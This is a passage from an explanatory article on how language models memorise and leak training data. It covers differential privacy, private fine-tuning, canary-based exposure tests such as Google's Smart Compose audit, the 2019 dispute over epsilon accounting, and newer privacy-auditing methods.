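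Google's test of about a million training samples detected no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training set. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for the larger Gemma 2. The researchers could not check VaultGemma's training data, and some passages may have been easy to predict. Still, the result fits the doubt raised in 2020. It doesn't violate the guarantee, which never treated all copies of a repeated text as a single record.

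### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who hold sensitive data fine-tune an existing model, training it further on their own records, rather than building one from scratch. Fine-tuning suits differential privacy better, since the model has already learned the language and a company usually knows which customer wrote each message. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reported good results at epsilons of 3 and 8. Larger models did better, which was encouraging after the concerns of 2020. Google now promotes the approach to businesses. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026), describes open-source tools for privately tuning Google's Gemma models.

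Training with differential privacy still reduces a model's performance, though by less than it once did. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites losses of several points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on articles about recent AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 33 to 38 percent, but with private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 8 the share was 32 percent, no better than before fine-tuning. On scientific topics, which were probably covered in the model's original training, the private version came within 3 points of the ordinary one.

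Private fine-tuning also protects only the new data. If the original model had already memorized someone's phone number from the web, the fine-tuned model may still reproduce it.

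## Testing for leakage before release

Even after cleaning the data and training carefully, a developer doesn't know how much the finished model leaks. Carlini and colleagues proposed a test based on canaries and their exposure scores. It lets a developer see whether a model needs stronger defenses and which training method leaks least, though it doesn't prevent leakage by itself.

### The canary test

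The developer starts by choosing a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. Carlini and colleagues report that the exact format makes little difference. But in their appendix, exposure after ten passes over the data ranged from 6.1 to 11.1 bits, depending on the format and on how much of the surrounding text the tester knew.

Canaries made of random strings unlike anything else in the training data approximate the worst case for memorization, while canaries that resemble ordinary text give a result closer to the average. The range of possible random values must also be large, because with only a hundred, one canary in a hundred would rank first by luck.

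Next, the developer inserts several canaries into the training data, some once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times. Real secrets also recur, for example when people forward an email, so the developer varies the counts to find how much repetition it takes before the model memorizes a string.

The developer then trains a test model on this data with exactly the settings planned for the final model. A test model that takes less compute to train could give misleading results, because even the batch size can greatly affect exposure.

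Finally, the developer plots each canary's exposure against its number of insertions. To estimate exposure without ranking every candidate, the developer scores a random sample of them, fits a bell-shaped curve to their log-perplexities, and calculates how much of the curve lies below the canary's log-perplexity. The curve has no lower cutoff, so an estimate can exceed the true maximum, which helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead of the rest.

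The plot helps most when two models are equally accurate, because a developer can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Carlini and colleagues trained a word-by-word language model with two groups of settings and got nearly identical accuracy. With one group, nine insertions were enough to make the canary extractable, while the other led to much less memorization.

Erlingsson and his colleagues also trained many versions of the model on 500 MB of Wikipedia text, with a canary of eight random words inserted five times. The most accurate version memorized the canary well enough that it could be extracted, but others were nearly as accurate and memorized less. A developer could reduce the risk of leakage by choosing one of those.

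### The test of Smart Compose

The number of insertions is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset. A translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences fully memorized a canary after four insertions. The result was very different for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence.

Google trained Smart Compose on the personal email of millions of people, so it could suggest a memorized phrase to a stranger. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries, each made of five or seven random words, into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion sequences. The tester knew the first two and last two words of each canary, which left one or three unknown in the middle.

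The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even at 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10 bits, which puts a canary in the top thousandth of its candidates. If three words are unknown and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, a billion or more other phrases rank ahead of the canary. If only one word is unknown, just a few dozen do, so an exposure of 10 bits is much less reassuring for short canaries. According to the paper, none of the canaries came close to being extractable.

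The team could use this to estimate how often such a phrase could recur before the model began to memorize it. They could then limit how often unique phrases occurred in the data, and add clipping and noise until the test detected no exposure. Google also used exposure in regression tests, which check that later changes to a system haven't brought back an old problem.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could ensure empirically that the model was "never at risk" of exposing private word sequences from anyone's email. Their test doesn't support a claim that strong. Its canaries were random words, and in another of their experiments a character-by-character model memorized random numbers more easily than random words. An email may contain text that is easier to memorize than any of the canaries.

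### Checking exposure against real extraction

Exposure is only useful if a high score means someone could recover the string. Checking this by trying every candidate takes too long for long secrets. Carlini and colleagues estimated it would take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor for 16-digit card numbers. They wrote a faster search that builds strings one token at a time, always extending the most probable partial string. It recovered a memorized nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion needed to try every candidate.

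They then trained a series of models to the same accuracy, with canaries that had about 30 bits of randomness, and ran the search on each. The search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never succeeded when it was below 31. Both values are close to the theoretical threshold of 30, the exposure of a canary that ranks first.

Canaries are artificial, so the researchers also looked for real secrets in the Enron emails. They trained a separate small model on the messages of each employee who had sent a social security number or card number. The ten secrets they tested had exposures between 10 and 52. The search recovered three of them within hours: a social security number with an exposure of 32, and two card numbers with exposures of 48 and 52. The maximum exposure for sixteen free digits is about 53 bits, so the threshold was less exact for real card numbers than for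 canaries.

The search also relied on the model's probabilities and the format of the secret, which a real attacker might not know. Exposure therefore measures the risk from a well-informed attacker, which is a sensible standard for testing before release.

### Why test a model that already has a guarantee

Developers still need such tests when they use differential privacy, because they can't tell from epsilon alone how much a model leaks. Epsilon is an upper limit, and the actual leakage may be far lower, as the low exposure at an epsilon of a billion suggested in the experiments on financial news.

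This gap between the guarantee and the real leakage led to a dispute in 2019. Each training step of DP-SGD loses a little privacy, and the developer must calculate the total loss. The simplest method is to add up the epsilons of all the steps. Refined methods, such as Rényi differential privacy, account more precisely for how the losses combine, so the developer can prove a smaller epsilon for the same amount of noise.

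In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) compared four of these methods. They trained image classifiers to the same epsilon under each one and ran a membership inference attack with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. At an epsilon of 10, the attack exposed none of the 10,000 training pictures under the two older methods, but 137 and 329 under the two refined ones. They concluded that "there is no way to obtain privacy for free," because definitions that require less noise also lead to higher measured leakage.

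Erlingsson had already discussed the work with Jayaraman and Evans, who thank him in the published paper for pointing out "key misunderstandings" in an early version. He and three colleagues from Google, including Mironov, also wrote a reply, *That which we call private* (2019), in which they accepted the measurements but interpreted them differently. Reaching an epsilon of 10 with the simplest method takes so much noise that the classifier loses 90 percent of its accuracy, and it leaks nothing because it has learned almost nothing. With Rényi differential privacy, the classifier needs much less noise and loses only 9 percent.

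The reply therefore compared models of about equal accuracy. Four of the classifiers had each lost about half their accuracy, and the attack exposed between 122 and 152 pictures in each, by the original paper's count. Their epsilons were 100, 100, 10 and 1, depending on the method. The leakage was similar, but the refined methods gave much tighter proven limits on it.

Erlingsson and colleagues then made the same point with single models, which they trained on shopping records and analyzed in several ways. For one model, the simplest method gave an epsilon of 8,421, a method called advanced composition gave 37,722, and Rényi differential privacy gave 10. The choice of method does not change what the model leaks. All three values are valid upper limits, and the lowest is the most informative.

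The reply is right about the mathematics, but the original warning still matters in practice. A developer who keeps a target epsilon of 10 but switches to a refined method of calculating it will add less noise and produce a leakier model. An epsilon is hard to interpret unless the developer also says how they calculated it. Measuring leakage directly avoids this problem.

### What an attack can prove

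A successful attack also provides a lower limit on epsilon. If a model is differentially private, the share of training records that an attack correctly identifies can't exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus delta. An attack that does better than this for some value of epsilon proves that the true value is higher. Erlingsson and colleagues derived this formula:

ε ≥ log((1 − δ) / (1 − advantage))

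The logarithm is natural, and the advantage is the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. For the model with the three upper limits, the attack identified 7.8 percent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, an advantage of 0.028. With a delta of 0.00001, the formula gives

log(0.99999 / 0.972) ≈ 0.03

The paper's table prints 0.04, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the argument. The model's true epsilon lies somewhere between about 0.03 and 10.

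That is a very wide range, partly because the formula uses only the difference between the two rates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses a tighter one:

ε ≥ log((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

For the same attack, this gives about 0.44, roughly fifteen times as high. The 2026 paper also replaces the measured rates with conservative statistical bounds, because an attack may do well by luck in a small number of trials.

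Even 0.44 is far below 10. The attack may have been too weak to find most of the leakage, or the analysis may have been too pessimistic, and these figures can't show which. But if the lower limit from an attack is above the epsilon the developer calculated, the private training code must contain an error, as Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*.

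### Choosing better canaries

The canary test's main weakness is that a pass shows only that these particular canaries did not leak. Panda and colleagues argue that this explains why developers of large models, including Google's Gemini team, found little memorization when they inserted random canaries, while outside researchers kept extracting training text from large models. The outside researchers were recovering whatever the models had memorized best, and the random canaries were not especially easy to memorize.

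Panda and colleagues looked for canaries that are easier to detect. They made each canary by adding one unexpected token to the end of an ordinary passage, then fine-tuned ten models on chat data that contained some of the canaries. They measured how many of the inserted canaries a simple membership inference attack could identify with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, the attack identified 4.2 percent when the added token was random and 49.6 percent when it was a new token that occurred nowhere else.

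The attack identified a larger share of new-token canaries than of random ones on nine of the ten models. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where it identified 28 percent of the new-token canaries and 44 percent of the random ones. Canaries built from unlikely pairs of tokens were easier to identify than random ones on all ten models, though often by a smaller margin than new-token canaries.

Inserting canaries with new tokens is a fair way to check a differential privacy guarantee, which is supposed to cover any record. But the 49.6 percent doesn't estimate the risk to someone's phone number, because no real email contains a token invented for a test. To check a guarantee, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 with an epsilon of 4 on data that included a random half of 1,000 canaries, then had the attacker make 100 guesses about which ones were included. Across four setups, the attack with new tokens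 showed with 95 percent confidence that epsilon was at least 0.74 to 1.24, compared with 0.05 to 0.13 for random canaries.

This kind of audit needs just one training run, whereas earlier ones trained many models with and without a given record. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that using a single run can produce a looser limit. In the audit by Panda and colleagues, even 100 correct guesses would have proved an epsilon of only 2.99 at 99 percent confidence, so the test could not have reached 4. When they shortened training so that the model saw each canary about once, with epsilon still at 4, the audit gave a result of zero, so such a result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

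Newer canaries have exposed gaps in these tests too. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write imaginary emails from an energy company, with its randomness turned up to make the text odd. They mixed these canaries with the Enron emails and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on the result.

One experiment used DP-SGD with very little noise and included each canary once. The warning level was set at an attack that catches 75 percent of the inserted canaries with a 25 percent false-alarm rate. Only the imaginary emails exceeded it. Random tokens, real emails, made-up personal details and a version of Panda's unlikely pairs stayed below it, so a developer who relied only on these would have passed a model that leaked.

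The most effective canary also depended on the model. When fine-tuning could change only a few parameters, fairly ordinary text was the easiest to memorize, and stranger text worked better as more parameters could change. Completely random tokens were often a poor test, since a canary can be too strange for the model to learn. This complicates the 2019 advice to use highly unusual canaries to test the worst case. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and recommend also using DP-SGD for sensitive data.

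A company may also keep its model private and release only text the model generates. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that canaries designed for testing a model work less well for testing this text, because very unusual training text has little influence on what the model writes. Mitchell and colleagues got a stronger test by training a second model on the generated text and looking for traces of the canaries in that model. They found that the generated text leaked less than the original model, but still enough to reconstruct parts of some canaries.

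All these tests require someone to plant canaries before training. If an outside auditor plants them, the data's owner might notice and remove them. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), which applied the method to models of DNA, found that simple statistical features could not distinguish the canaries from real sequences.

In *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, Rossi et al. (2025) propose testing an already trained model with random strings that occur naturally in its training data, such as the SSH keys people use to log in to servers. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the originals. This requires no retraining, but the auditor has to know which strings were in the training data.
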